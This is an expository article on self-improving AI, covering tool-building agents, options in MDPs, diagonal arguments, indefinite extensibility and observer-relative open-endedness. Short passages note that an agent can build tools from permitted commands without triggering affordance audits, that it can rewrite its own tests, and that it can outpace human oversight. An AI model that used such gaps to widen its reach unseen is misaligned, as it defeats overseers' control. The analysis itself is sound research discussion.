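# Self-improving AI whose possible actions are not fixed in advance

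## What a self-improving AI is, and how its actions could fail to be fixed

A self-improving AI is a system that changes its own code, training or tools, or builds its successor, to perform better. Most formal models of AI describe a system that chooses from a list of actions the modeller wrote down beforehand. A chess program fits that description well. The rules give White twenty legal first moves and determine which moves are legal in every later position, and the program cannot add new ones through practice.

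A coding agent is harder to describe this way. It is a language model that can read files, edit them and run programs on a computer. Suppose it needs a dozen commands to find every place in a large project that depends on one function. It may save those commands as a small named program and then run the whole procedure with one command. *Unsupervised Tool Evolution for Coding Agents in Data-Lake Analytics* (2026), a paper on agents that answer questions from large collections of files, defines a tool as a named program that joins the agent's action space, stays there from task to task, and runs as a single action. Using fewer steps matters because those agents work under a step limit. If the limit is fifty, an agent can carry out a thirty-step procedure only once, but it can run the same procedure up to fifty times once it is saved as a tool.

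Whether the agent has gained a new action depends on what counts as an action. It could type any command from the start, including every command inside the tool, so it has no new options at the level of keystrokes, but it has one more at the level of named operations. People disagree about what self-improvement can achieve partly because they disagree about which level matters and whether any change could add options at every level.

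### The basic terms

An *agent* observes its surroundings, acts, and observes again until it has reason to stop. A cook who tastes a soup, adds salt and tastes again is an agent. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, classifies a language model as an agent if it runs in a loop with tools and memory, but not if it answers once and halts.

The *action space* is the set of actions that an agent can choose from in a model of that agent. For example, a model of a customer at a vending machine might include only pressing the buttons. Because the action space is part of the model, it can omit actions that the real agent could take, such as kicking the machine.

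A *policy* is the rule, possibly a probabilistic one, by which an agent selects its next action given what it has observed, such as a driver's habit of braking at an amber light. A *capability* is a kind of task that a system can complete with given tools, time and computing power. A home baker, for example, can make a loaf of bread with an oven and an afternoon, but not without the oven. People often leave out these conditions when they talk about what an AI "can do". Harding and Sharadin (2024) observed in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that evaluating capabilities had become its own field before anyone had examined what it means to have one.

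An *affordance* is a use that an object or situation offers to a particular agent. A high shelf offers storage to a tall adult but not to a toddler. An *evaluator* is whatever judges a system's outputs or changes. A driving examiner is an everyday example; in software, the evaluator is usually a test suite, a proof checker or a second model acting as judge. Chen and colleagues include the evaluator in their definition of self-improvement because a new version can be better only by some evaluator's standard.

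Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, put most of this into symbols. They describe an agent at time $t$ by its configuration

$$\mathcal{A}_t = (\theta_t, \Sigma_t), \qquad \Sigma_t = (p_t, m_t, \mathcal{T}_t, g_t).$$

Here $\theta_t$ stands for the numerical parameters of the language model and $\Sigma_t$ for the scaffold, the ordinary software around it: prompts $p_t$, memory $m_t$, tools $\mathcal{T}_t$ and control logic $g_t$. Model and scaffold together determine the policy $\pi_{\theta_t,\Sigma_t}$. Self-improvement is then an update

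$$\mathcal{A}_{t+1} = \mathcal{U}\big(\mathcal{A}_{1:t},\ \mathcal{E}(\pi_{\theta_t,\Sigma_t};\, \Sigma_t,\, \mathcal{C}_t)\big).$$

In the formula, the agent runs its policy on some tasks $\mathcal{C}_t$. The run, $\mathcal{E}$, produces a signal, such as test results or a proposed edit. The update rule $\mathcal{U}$ uses that signal to make a lasting change to the parameters or the scaffold. It also takes the record of earlier configurations, in case it needs to go back to one. Because the change has to last, an agent that learns a useful fact during one job and loses it at the end has adapted but has not improved itself in this sense.

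### Three routes to improvement

An agent can edit its own code and tools. *Live-SWE-agent* (2025) points out that software agents are themselves software, so an agent that can repair someone else's program can apply the same skill to its own. Its agent starts with little more than a command line, and its designers instruct it to consider after each step whether a new tool would help. These tools are a borderline case by the standard of Ren and colleagues because, as the survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) notes, the agent mostly reuses them in later steps of the same job. Other systems make changes that persist. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) cites SICA, a coding agent that modified its own codebase with basic file-editing tools and then did better on benchmarks. The Darwin Gödel Machine also rewrites its own agent code.

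A self-improving agent can add to its possible actions by building a tool, but it may then use that tool rarely or never. *SelfSearch* (2026) reports how often agents used tools on later tasks that they had built while improving themselves. Averaged over two lineages, agents running on GPT used their text-search tools on 8.6% of tasks, and agents running on DeepSeek on 23.6%. For a tool that displays a chosen range of lines in a file, the figures were 40.3% and 33.8%. The GPT agents had also written a reader for the records of earlier runs, but they never used it in the later tests. The number of tools these agents had built would therefore have been a poor guide to what they did later.

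A system can also retrain on its own outputs. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, plays against itself and uses search to find better moves than its network would pick alone. It then trains the network on the results, so the next round of search starts from a better network. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) treats this as improvement through data, with the system's design held fixed. AlphaZero reached superhuman strength this way, but its legal moves stayed the same. Language models can similarly train on their own solutions to problems after a checker removes the wrong ones.

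Ren and colleagues explain the formal difference between the two routes. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, usually models a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of passing from one state to another, and a reward. Retraining changes the policy but not the process. Adding a tool changes the set of actions and so creates a different process. However, some edits to the scaffold don't change the set of actions. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* describes SIGA, a system for operating simulators, which improved in its main comparison while its tools stayed constant. The gains came from better notes and stored procedures.

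The remaining route is to build a successor, which may have a different design from its builder. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good's argument covers how capable each generation is, but not whether a later generation would have kinds of action that an earlier one lacked.

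No system is yet fully self-improving. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that it had not yet built an AI that designs and develops its own successor without human help. By its own count, its Claude models had by then written more than 80% of the code it was merging, but people still chose most of the goals. Yang's definition, in the Stanford doctoral thesis *Continually Self-Improving AI* (2026), requires a system to keep absorbing knowledge into its parameters without losing old abilities, to generate training material that improves it more than existing human material would, and to choose its own learning algorithm.

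For that last requirement, Yang compares two ways of looking for better algorithms. In neural architecture search, a program tries designs from a space that engineers have defined. Yang's system instead proposes research ideas in ordinary language and tests them by running code, which Yang calls an "unbounded action space". The phrase is a fair way to contrast the system with a search over predefined designs, but it would need more support as a mathematical claim, because a system that writes ideas of limited length in a fixed alphabet can write only finitely many of them.

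Genewein and colleagues add a mechanism that doesn't fit neatly into any of these routes, in which groups of agents could divide up work, specialise, and put the effort they save into further growth. They also think specialisation among today's agents is often superficial, and that most of the gain comes from running many agents in parallel.

### Growth in actions, concepts and standards

So far "growth" has mostly meant new actions. A system might also gain new concepts, or new standards for judging its results, and any of these can happen without the others.

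A new concept changes what a system can represent. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (Cao and Yang, 2026) distinguishes searching within a space of solutions from changing the space, and includes negative numbers among its examples of the change. Someone who knows only the counting numbers can write down $x + 5 = 3$, but the equation has no answer among them. Negative numbers provide an answer to it and to a whole family of problems about debts, temperatures and directions. The person has learned no new physical operation, but the symbols can now represent something they could not represent before. In software, concepts and actions are hard to separate, because a saved function can be run and can also be used to express later solutions. The word *primitive* covers both, meaning a basic concept, function or operation from which solutions are built.

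The standard for judging an AI can stay fixed while everything else about it changes. A coding agent may write a thousand tools to pass the same set of tests. If it also begins to write the tests and decide which ones count, it changes what counts as improvement. Chen and colleagues' central distinction is between bounded self-refinement, which works against a fixed, external evaluator, and what they call open-ended recursive self-improvement, which changes both the system and the criteria. (Elsewhere, "open-ended" more often describes a process that keeps producing things an observer finds new and can learn from.) Nearly all of the 1,250 papers they gathered fall in the bounded category. Their sorting was approximate, with much of it done by keyword rules and corrected by one person, but the imbalance is too large to be explained by sorting errors.

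New concepts can be hard to judge by standards set in advance. Cao and Yang call the difficulty of inventing durable new primitives the vocabulary gap, and the difficulty of telling which ones are worth keeping the verifier gap. The verifier gap arises because a new concept may prove useful on problems that nobody could state before the concept existed, so a test written beforehand cannot include them. New tools are usually easier to judge. For example, an agent that builds a faster file search can time it on the files it already has.

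### Changes inside the system and changes in its reach

A system can also become able to do more without changing itself. For example, a coding agent that is given an internet connection, a password or a budget can complete tasks it couldn't before, even though its parameters and code are the same.

Apollo Research's *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* distinguishes a system's "absolute capabilities", the full set of behaviours it could exhibit, from its "available affordances", the resources and opportunities it currently has for affecting the world, such as internet access. In this framework, the available affordances determine which capabilities the system can exercise now. A developer can restrict these affordances without changing the model.

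The two kinds of change interact. An affordance depends on the agent, so a change inside the agent can give it new options in surroundings that have not changed. A manual in Japanese, for example, becomes much more useful to a reader who learns Japanese. A change in the surroundings can also lead to a change in the agent. An agent that gains access to a library of programs can copy one into its own scaffold, making that program part of the system. In practice, one often has to ask both whether the agent acquired a new method and whether someone, possibly the agent itself, gave it new access.

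### Why forecasters and overseers care

People who forecast AI progress usually start with tasks they can list. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks these systems can complete, and forecasters extend the trend. When METR tested Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, it could establish only that this length was at least 16 hours. Anthropic quotes METR's explanation that the model had come close to the limit of the existing tasks. METR can extend that limit by writing harder tasks of a familiar sort. A kind of ability that nobody has thought to test is a harder problem for forecasters, because they have no scores to extrapolate.

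Overseers also depend on lists of the folders an agent may read, the sites it may contact, and the operations that need a person's approval. Apollo Research recommends an audit whenever someone proposes to change a system's affordances. That works well for a new internet connection, which an engineer has to request. But an agent can also build itself a tool from commands it already has permission to run, without anyone proposing a change.

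## Very large sets of possibilities and sets that can never be completed

A computer's output, whether a chess move, an email, or a program that builds a better program, is a string of symbols from a fixed alphabet $A$. The set $A^*$ of all finite strings over $A$ is a fixed totality, meaning that its members are settled before the system acts and nothing the system does can add one. If outputs also have a maximum length $L$, the set is finite, with $k + k^2 + \dots + k^L$ members for an alphabet of $k$ symbols. On this view, an AI's action space never grows, however much the system rewrites itself.

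As a claim about strings, this is correct. It also gives a toddler at a keyboard the same action space as a novelist, so it may leave out most of what people want to know. Whether it settles anything about self-improvement depends on what "not fixed" means, and there are at least four candidates:

1. The set of possible outputs is fixed, but the system can find more of it within its budget of time and computing power.
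2. The outputs stay the same but have new effects, because the tools, access or other agents around the system change.
3. The set is definite, but no program can list all its members.
4. There is no completed set, because any definite collection of possibilities yields a further one outside it.

### Finding more within the same budget

Suppose an agent has ten commands and needs a particular sequence of twelve. With no hints, it has $10^{12}$ sequences to search, which takes up to 32 years at a thousand trials a second. Now suppose it has saved three routines of four commands each, and the solution consists of those routines in some order. Counting each routine as a command, the agent has thirteen commands and needs a sequence of only three, so it has $13^3 = 2{,}197$ sequences to search, which takes at most about two seconds. The routines shorten the search, but the agent could already have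 entered the same twelve commands without them.

The saving depends on having the right routines. If the solution doesn't use them, a search through all twelve-command sequences now covers $13^{12}$ possibilities, about 23 times as many as before. The agent can find all three routines in one pass through the $10^4$ sequences of four commands, provided it can test whether a routine is useful in isolation. If it can only test whether the whole problem is solved, it can't tell good routines from bad ones during this short search.

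Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, gave multi-step actions a general mathematical form by adding what they call options to Markov decision processes. An option has a set of states in which it can start, a policy to follow, and a probability of stopping in each state. An ordinary action is an option that lasts one step. A multi-step option for opening a door can start only where there is a door. Its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the option stops when the agent recognises that the door is open.

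An agent that chooses among options still produces a stream of ordinary actions. Any policy over options therefore determines a policy over ordinary actions, which Sutton and colleagues call the flat policy. (The flat policy usually needs some memory, because picking up a cup and putting it down may require different actions in the same state.) Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest expected reward, with later rewards discounted, that the agent can achieve from state $s$. Adding options leaves $V^*(s)$ unchanged. Taking away the ordinary actions and leaving only a set $\mathcal{O}$ of options can make things worse:

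$$V^*_{\mathcal{O}}(s) \le V^*(s).$$

Options change how fast the agent can plan. Sutton and colleagues tested this on a grid of four rooms joined by hallways. The agent could move up, down, left or right, and each move went in the intended direction two times in three. They also gave it eight options for walking from anywhere in a room to one of that room's exits. The planner worked in rounds, estimating the value of each cell from the values of the cells it could reach next. When the goal was in a hallway, two rounds of planning with the hallway options produced a complete optimal policy, while two rounds with only single moves produced accurate values only within two cells of the goal. When the goal was in the middle of a room, the hallway options alone couldn't solve the task, and combining them with single moves worked best. They also cite work in which extra options slowed planning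 down.

In this model, an option takes as much time as the actions inside it, so the best achievable reward stays the same. The data-lake agents, however, had a limit that counted each tool call as one step, so a saved tool extended what they could finish. A system can therefore gain capabilities without any change to its set of possible strings.

### The same outputs with new effects

A command that transfers a hundred euros moves money only if the computer has access to a bank account. To put this in symbols, let $S$ be the set of strings the system can produce and $E(s, w)$ the outcome of producing string $s$ in surroundings $w$. The outcomes within the system's reach are

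$$R(w) = \{E(s,w) : s \in S\}.$$

The set $S$ can stay fixed while $R(w)$ grows or shrinks. In a Markov decision process, this corresponds to keeping the same actions but changing the probabilities of their outcomes.

Other agents can make the same difference. If an agent sends the message "find the error in this proof" to a program that only stores messages, it gets no reply. If a stronger model later takes over that inbox, the same message gets an answer, even though the sender has not changed.

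A defender of the fixed list could include the surroundings in the model by listing every string together with every situation in which the system might produce it. That could make the set of possibilities fixed again, but the alphabet determines only the strings, so the defender needs a separate argument, perhaps from physics, that the possible situations form a complete set. Some theorists think nobody can list even the uses of one ordinary object. And a set that is complete in principle may be of little help to an engineer who approves a list of commands without knowing which services they will reach months later.

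### A definite set that no program can list

A function is computable if a fixed procedure gives its value in a finite number of steps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* uses the factorial as an example. The factorial of 4 is 4 times the factorial of 3, and so on down to the factorial of 0, which is 1. A computable function is *total* if its procedure gives an answer for every whole number. Many programs run forever on some inputs, so the functions they compute are not total.

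Suppose a program prints an endless list $f_1, f_2, f_3, \dots$ of total computable functions. Define a new function by

$$g(n) = f_n(n) + 1.$$

Suppose the list begins with doubling, squaring and the function that always gives 7:

| | $n=1$ | $n=2$ | $n=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1(n) = 2n$ | **2** | 4 | 6 |
| $f_2(n) = n^2$ | 1 | **4** | 9 |
| $f_3(n) = 7$ | 7 | 7 | **7** |
| $g(n)$ | 3 | 5 | 8 |

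The function $g$ is computable because a program can find $g(n)$ by running the listing program until it prints the $n$th function, calculating that function's value at $n$, and adding 1. Each step finishes because every function on the list is total. But $g$ differs from every $f_n$ at $n$, so it is not on the list. Adding $g$ to the top of the list doesn't help, because the same construction then gives another missing function. So no program can list all the total computable functions and nothing else.

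This bears on the argument from the alphabet. Every program is a string, and a machine can list all programs by going through the strings in order of length and discarding those that break the rules of the programming language. The list includes programs for all the total functions, mixed in with programs that sometimes run forever, but no program can print exactly the ones that always give an answer. Being able to list every string therefore does not guarantee being able to list only those that do a given job.

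Logicians call a set $P$ *productive* if there is a computable procedure that takes any program printing only members of $P$, even one that never stops, and returns a member that the program never prints. No program can therefore print all of $P$ and nothing else. The programs for total functions form a productive set, by the construction of $g$ with a small adjustment for lists that are empty or finite. The true sentences of arithmetic form another. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, any program that prints only true sentences of arithmetic misses some, and a procedure can construct one that it misses.

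In *Recursively Enumerable Sets of Positive Integers and Their Decision Problems* (1944), the logician Emil Post defined a "creative" set as a listable set whose complement is productive, and concluded that mathematical thinking must remain essentially creative. That conclusion goes further than the theorem, because the step that produces the missing member is mechanical. A self-improving program could construct $g$, add it to its list and repeat this forever. But a program that does this without outside input is still one program, and it generates one listable set. If everything in that set is a total function, the construction gives a total function that the program will never reach. Everything the system produces is listable, but the set of things one might want it to produce is not.

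### No completed set at all

Most mathematicians would say that the total computable functions form a definite set, because every program either answers on all inputs or doesn't. The philosopher Michael Dummett argued that some concepts don't have a definite set of instances. *Varieties of Indefinite Extensibility* (Uzquiano, 2015) describes such concepts as indefinitely extensible, meaning that we can use any definite totality of their instances to characterise a further one.

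The standard example is the ordinal numbers, which represent positions in a sequence: first, second, third and so on. After all the finite positions comes $\omega$, then $\omega + 1$, and so on. Wright (2019), in *How did the serpent of inconsistency enter Frege's paradise?*, gives the argument that the ordinals are indefinitely extensible. Any definite collection of ordinals, together with all the smaller ones, is well-ordered, which means that every non-empty part of it has a first member. There is therefore an ordinal for the length of the whole sequence. Adding one more element at the end gives a longer sequence, whose ordinal is not in the original collection. If *all* the ordinals formed a definite collection, this argument would give an ordinal that was not among them, a contradiction known as the Burali-Forti paradox.

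Dummett's definition of indefinite extensibility refers to a "definite" collection. Wright objects that "definite" presumably just means "not indefinitely extensible", which makes the definition circular. Dropping the word doesn't work either, because the collection could then contain all the sets, leaving no further set to extend it. If the collection must instead leave something out, every concept trivially counts as indefinitely extensible.

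Wright avoids the circle with an analysis from earlier work with Stewart Shapiro. Instead of asking whether a concept $P$ is extensible outright, one asks whether it is extensible *with respect to* some property $\Pi$ of collections. It is if there is a function $F$ such that, for every collection $Q$ of $P$s that has the property $\Pi$:

1. $F(Q)$ is a $P$;
2. $F(Q)$ is not in $Q$;
3. $Q$ with $F(Q)$ added still has the property $\Pi$.

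The whole numbers are extensible with respect to *finite*, because any non-empty finite collection of them has a largest member and one can add the next number. The truths of arithmetic are extensible with respect to *listable*, by Gödel's construction, and the total computable functions fit the same pattern. The cases differ in how long the process can continue:

| Concept | Property the collection keeps | What one adds | When the process ends |
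|---|---|---|---|
| Whole number | Finite | The next number after the largest | After infinitely many steps, when the collection is no longer finite |
| Total computable function | Listable | The function $g$ | Before the first uncountable ordinal |
| Truth of arithmetic | Listable | A Gödel sentence | Before the first uncountable ordinal |
| Ordinal | Has an order type | The next ordinal | Never |

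The middle two rows end where they do because there are only countably many programs, meaning they can be paired off with the whole numbers, but uncountably many countable ordinals. Wright calls a concept indefinitely extensible without qualification only if some property survives a limitless series of additions. The ordinals meet this standard and the whole numbers do not, at least if one accepts Cantor's principle that every infinite series of ordinals has a limit beyond it. Someone who rejects the principle can agree with Dummett that the whole numbers qualify too.

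Many philosophers deny that any of this prevents us from talking about everything at once. In *Unrestricted Quantification*, Florio (2014) calls them absolutists and their opponents relativists. When absolutists say that the empty set has no members, they mean none whatsoever, not just none within some limited range. They usually answer the paradoxes by denying that every condition determines a set. For example, they can say that all the ordinals exist and that we can speak about all of them, but they don't form a set and have no ordinal of their own.

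Absolutists also argue that relativists cannot state their own view. Suppose a relativist says, "For every range of things, there is something outside it." If the statement covers every range, it covers the range that the speaker is talking about. Something in that range would then have to be outside it, which is a contradiction. If the statement doesn't cover every range, it leaves open that some range contains everything. Florio describes several replies that relativists have tried. In one, they offer a template that they can apply to any range an opponent proposes, instead of making one claim about all ranges. In another, due to Kit Fine, they say that any range *could* be extended, in a special sense of "could".

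The absolutist has a different problem. According to Wright, anyone who denies that the ordinals as a whole have an ordinal must know, before accepting any limit such as $\omega$, that the numbers below it are not already all the ordinals. If someone says that there are too many sets to form a set, one can ask why they don't form a larger kind of collection. *Indefinite Divisibility* calls such a collection a "set+" and notes that one can go on to a "set++", so any stopping point looks arbitrary. Shapiro and Wright (2006), in *All Things Indefinitely Extensible*, conclude that each available position has difficulties that would look decisive if the other positions were any better.

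### What finite memory rules out

A physical computer is more limited than this mathematics assumes. A machine with $N$ bits of memory has at most $2^N$ internal states. For one gigabyte of memory, that number is finite but has about 2.4 billion digits. If the machine is deterministic and receives no input, it either halts within $2^N$ steps or returns to an earlier state and repeats forever. If it does receive input, a finite table could still list its next state and output for every combination of state and input symbol.

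For a sealed machine, this objection refutes the claims that no program can list the machine's possibilities and that they form no completed set. The construction of $g$ also fails. For example, there are $2^3 = 8$ functions that take one of three inputs and return 0 or 1, so we can list them all. The table has eight rows, one for each function, but only three columns, one for each input, so no diagonal passes through every row.

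Finite memory does not prevent the other two kinds of growth. A set whose size has 2.4 billion digits is far too large for any machine to search, so saved routines can still bring new parts of it within reach. A machine can also affect more of the world when someone gives it a password, even if its memory stays the same.

A machine with a fixed amount of memory has a finite number of possible states, but an AI system may be able to add memory by renting storage, keeping notes on other computers or building a larger successor. Its memory is finite at every moment but need not stay below any limit $N$ chosen in advance. Its possible states would then be like the whole numbers, in that every stage is finite and a larger one can follow. Whether this growth can continue forever depends on physics. If the matter and energy within reach are finite, it ends at some finite stage.

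Even with unlimited memory, a computer's outputs would not be indefinitely extensible in Wright's unqualified sense. A concept that is extensible in that sense has enough instances to give every ordinal a different one. A computer's outputs are finite strings over a finite alphabet, and there are only countably many of those, which is too few. The argument from the alphabet therefore does succeed against this kind of extensibility, whatever the machine learns or builds.

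An AI system may have to work on a set that no program can list, for example if its users want it to prove truths of arithmetic of any length. Nobody could give it in advance a program that prints all the true sentences of arithmetic and no false ones. But a physical system will only ever state finitely many of these truths, and the true sentences below any given length form a finite list. Some program prints that list, although nobody may know which one.

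## Open-endedness as novelty that an observer can learn from

A machine's possible outputs can form a fixed list even if nobody can write the list down or search it. To someone watching the machine, whether they could have predicted an output may matter more than whether it was on the list. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) defines open-endedness in terms of what an observer can predict. Under this definition, a system is open-ended for an observer if it keeps producing things that are new to that observer and that the observer can learn from.

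### The definition

A system produces a sequence of artifacts $X_1, X_2, X_3, \dots$, which could be research papers, game strategies or designs for aircraft. After seeing the first $t$ of them, the observer has a statistical model and uses it to predict some later artifact $X_T$. The loss $\ell(t,T)$ measures how bad that prediction is, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over any randomness in the system. The system shows *novelty* if

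$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

In words, freeze the observer's model at time $t$ and pick any later artifact. An artifact that is even harder to predict always comes after it. The system is *learnable* if

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall\, t' \text{ with } t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

That is, an observer who has seen more of the history predicts any given artifact better.

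Suppose a laboratory publishes one paper a month, and each paper uses every idea from the earlier papers and adds one of its own. A student's loss is the number of ideas in a paper that the student hasn't met. After reading $t$ papers, the student's loss on paper $T$ is $T-t$:

| | Paper 4 | Paper 5 | Paper 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After reading 1 paper | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| After reading 2 papers | 2 | 3 | 4 |
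| After reading 3 papers | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The loss rises along each row, so the papers are novel, and falls down each column, so they are learnable.

The learnability condition is strict because every extra artifact has to improve the observer's predictions, so a single confusing paper would violate it. Hughes and colleagues suggest a weaker version in which more history only has to be unlikely to make predictions worse. The novelty condition is less strict because it sets no minimum size for the increase in loss. A loss that rises from 0.9 to 0.99 to 0.999 without ever reaching 1 would satisfy it.

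What counts as interesting depends on the observer's loss. For example, a student who studies methods and ignores fonts has chosen a loss that leaves fonts out. The observer must choose the loss without knowing the system. Otherwise, they could discard the system's artifacts and be "surprised" by their own inventions. But this rule brings back the verifier gap, as any standard set in advance can.

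### Test cases

| System | Observer | Novelty | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise on a screen | Someone who makes the same forecast for every future frame | Fails | Holds until the observer knows the distribution |
| Program printing ever larger primes | Someone who knows the rule and can compute it | Fails | Fails, as nothing is left to learn |
| Program printing ever larger primes | Someone who always expects the last number again | Holds | Holds |
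| AlphaGo during training | Human expert | Holds | Holds |
| AlphaGo during training | Average player | Holds | Fails after a while |
| AlphaGo during training | Oracle who knows perfect play | Fails | Fails, as nothing is left to learn |
| Biological evolution | Biologist with a fossil record | Probably holds | Probably holds |
| Language model that has stopped training | Someone able to model its training data | Fails | Holds until the observer knows the distribution |
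| Language model that has stopped training | Person with ordinary memory, over a broad subject | Appears to hold | Holds until the person starts forgetting |

Noise on a screen does not count as novel because every frame comes from the same distribution, so no frame is harder to predict than another. If someone keeps switching the screen to unrelated distributions, the frames may stay surprising, but they are not learnable because the earlier distributions don't help the observer predict the next one.

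The primes are more awkward for the definition. Suppose an observer always predicts that the last number will repeat, and its loss is the distance from the true answer. After seeing 2, 3 and 5, it is wrong by 2 about the next prime, 7, and by 6 about the one after, 11. Once it has seen 7, it is wrong by only 4 about 11. The error is larger for primes further ahead and shrinks as the observer sees more of the sequence, so both conditions hold exactly. They also hold for a program that counts 1, 2, 3 and so on. Counting is therefore open-ended under the definition if the observer learns badly enough, and the definition needs some restriction on observers to prevent this.

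For AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, the artifacts are the successive strategies it reaches in training. Experts find them novel because they include winning moves that a professional would rarely play, and learnable because people who study them win more often. As with AlphaZero, the legal moves never changed, so a system can be open-ended in this sense without gaining new actions. AlphaGo can't stay open-ended forever, though, because Go is a finite game. Hughes and colleagues allow for this by calling a system *finitely* open-ended if the conditions hold up to some time $\tau$. Their example is AdA, an agent that learned to solve tasks drawn from 25 billion variants in a simulated 3D world. Its novelty began to level off after about a month of training.

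Hughes and colleagues name evolution as an open-ended system but don't explain why it qualifies. Their treatment of POET, an algorithm that evolves obstacle courses together with agents that cross them, suggests how the argument would go. Each mutation in POET is small, so a course's ancestry is a good guide to its features. Similarly, a biologist who knows early mammals could predict a bat better than one who knows only fish. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) describes evolution as "effectively open-ended" on geological timescales, which is a weaker claim than saying it will produce new things forever.

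A language model that has stopped training resembles the noisy screen. An observer could in principle learn the distribution it draws its outputs from, after which only random variation would remain unpredictable. This argument applies to a bare model that answers the same kind of prompt repeatedly. An agent built around the model can keep notes and tools, so its scaffold changes while its parameters stay fixed. Hughes and colleagues cite Voyager, a Minecraft-playing agent that built a library of tested skills this way.

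### When the observer cannot keep up

Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs better and better aircraft. The system is open-ended to an engineering student, who finds the designs both novel and learnable. It isn't open-ended to a mouse, which may find the designs novel but can't learn from them, or to a superintelligent alien, who understands the designs but already knew everything in them.

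At first, the average Go player can learn from the program, like the student. Eventually the program's style becomes so strange that studying it no longer improves the player's game, which leaves the player like the mouse. By the definition, the program is then no longer open-ended for that player, although it may still be getting stronger. Forgetting can have a similar effect. Someone reading ever harder encyclopaedia articles will eventually forget the early ones, and a reader who has forgotten what a derivative is will struggle with the chain rule.

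A system can thus stop being open-ended either because it no longer produces anything new or because its observer can no longer follow what it produces. Telling the two apart requires a second measure, such as the system's win rate against older versions of itself. Hughes and colleagues also consider the second case a safety problem, since people can't oversee a system they no longer understand.

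*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) treats this dependence on the observer as a property of information itself. It defines *epiplexity* as the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. An encrypted message, for example, looks like noise to someone without the key. The measure includes both useful and useless structure, so a high value need not mean that the observer has learned anything that helps with a task.

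Later papers have used the definition of Hughes and colleagues. *ROTATE* (2025) argues that its method for training agents to work with unfamiliar partners satisfies it, and *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) adopts it while acknowledging that it makes novelty subjective. One reply is that the question becomes objective once the observer is fixed, because researchers can then measure how well that observer, whether people or a language model, predicts what comes next. *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of simulated communities of language-model agents, has a separate model read the logs afterwards and pick out what is new and interesting. The agents never see this model's judgements, which makes the judgements harder to exploit. But the model has limits, so its failure to notice something new is weak evidence that nothing new was there.

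Hughes and colleagues also reply, more ambitiously, that all reasonable observers may approximate Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that considers every program consistent with the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. They would then eventually agree on which systems are open-ended, which would deal with the observer who finds counting surprising. But if a sealed, deterministic program produces the data, that program is among the hypotheses, and the ideal observer's predictions approach certainty. Such an observer would find little lasting surprise in any program that runs without outside input, including one that rewrites itself. No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, so every actual observer falls short of the ideal and could go on being surprised.

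### Two definitions without an observer

Researchers in artificial life, who study lifelike processes in simulation, have tried to define open-ended evolution without an observer's judgement of what is surprising. Adams, Zenil and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms*, start from the fact that a finite deterministic system, left alone, must eventually repeat itself. They divide a larger system into an "organism" and an "environment" and require two things of the organism:

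1. *Unbounded evolution*: its sequence of states, or of the rules that govern it, goes on without repeating for longer than the maximum for an isolated system of the same size.
2. *Innovation*: its sequence of states is one that no isolated system of that kind could produce under any fixed rule.

They tested this on rows of cells, each holding 0 or 1. At every step a rule sets each cell's next value from its own value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules. A row of five cells has $2^5 = 32$ states, so under a fixed rule it must repeat within 32 steps. Adams and colleagues let the organism's rule change over time in three ways, and counted how often samples met both conditions:

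| What changes the organism's rule | 3 cells | 5 cells | 7 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own state and rule, and an environment of equal size | 0.02% | 3.41% | 1.06% |
| The environment alone | 42.47% | 10.43% | 0.7% |
| Random flips | 7.42% | 2.76% | 0.00047% |

They conclude that only the mechanism that uses the organism's own state "scales" to larger systems. Rows of three to seven cells are limited evidence for this, especially as the percentages for that mechanism fluctuate (at six cells the figure is 0.03%). Larger environments raised its figures at every size, which is better evidence for their view that the organism draws its novelty from outside.

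The organism and its environment together are still bounded. If each has five cells, the organism's state, its rule and the environment's state have $2^5 \times 2^8 \times 2^5 = 262{,}144$ combinations, so the pair must repeat within that many steps, even if the organism alone takes more than 32 steps to repeat. Whether a system is open-ended therefore depends on what one counts as part of it. A sealed computer fails the test, but an agent running on the same computer could pass if it exchanges data with the internet.

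Some theorists want to explain how new rules could arise inside a system. *An Open-Ended Approach to Understanding Local, Emergent Conservation Laws in Biological Evolution* (2024) objects that in many models the changes come from constant outside intervention. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) argues that a single finite system cannot produce unlimited novelty, so any such novelty must come from beyond the individual. *A Matter of Time* (2026) proposes testing whether novelty keeps exceeding what a fixed, finite description generates. A program that receives nothing from outside always fails this test, because its own code is such a description.

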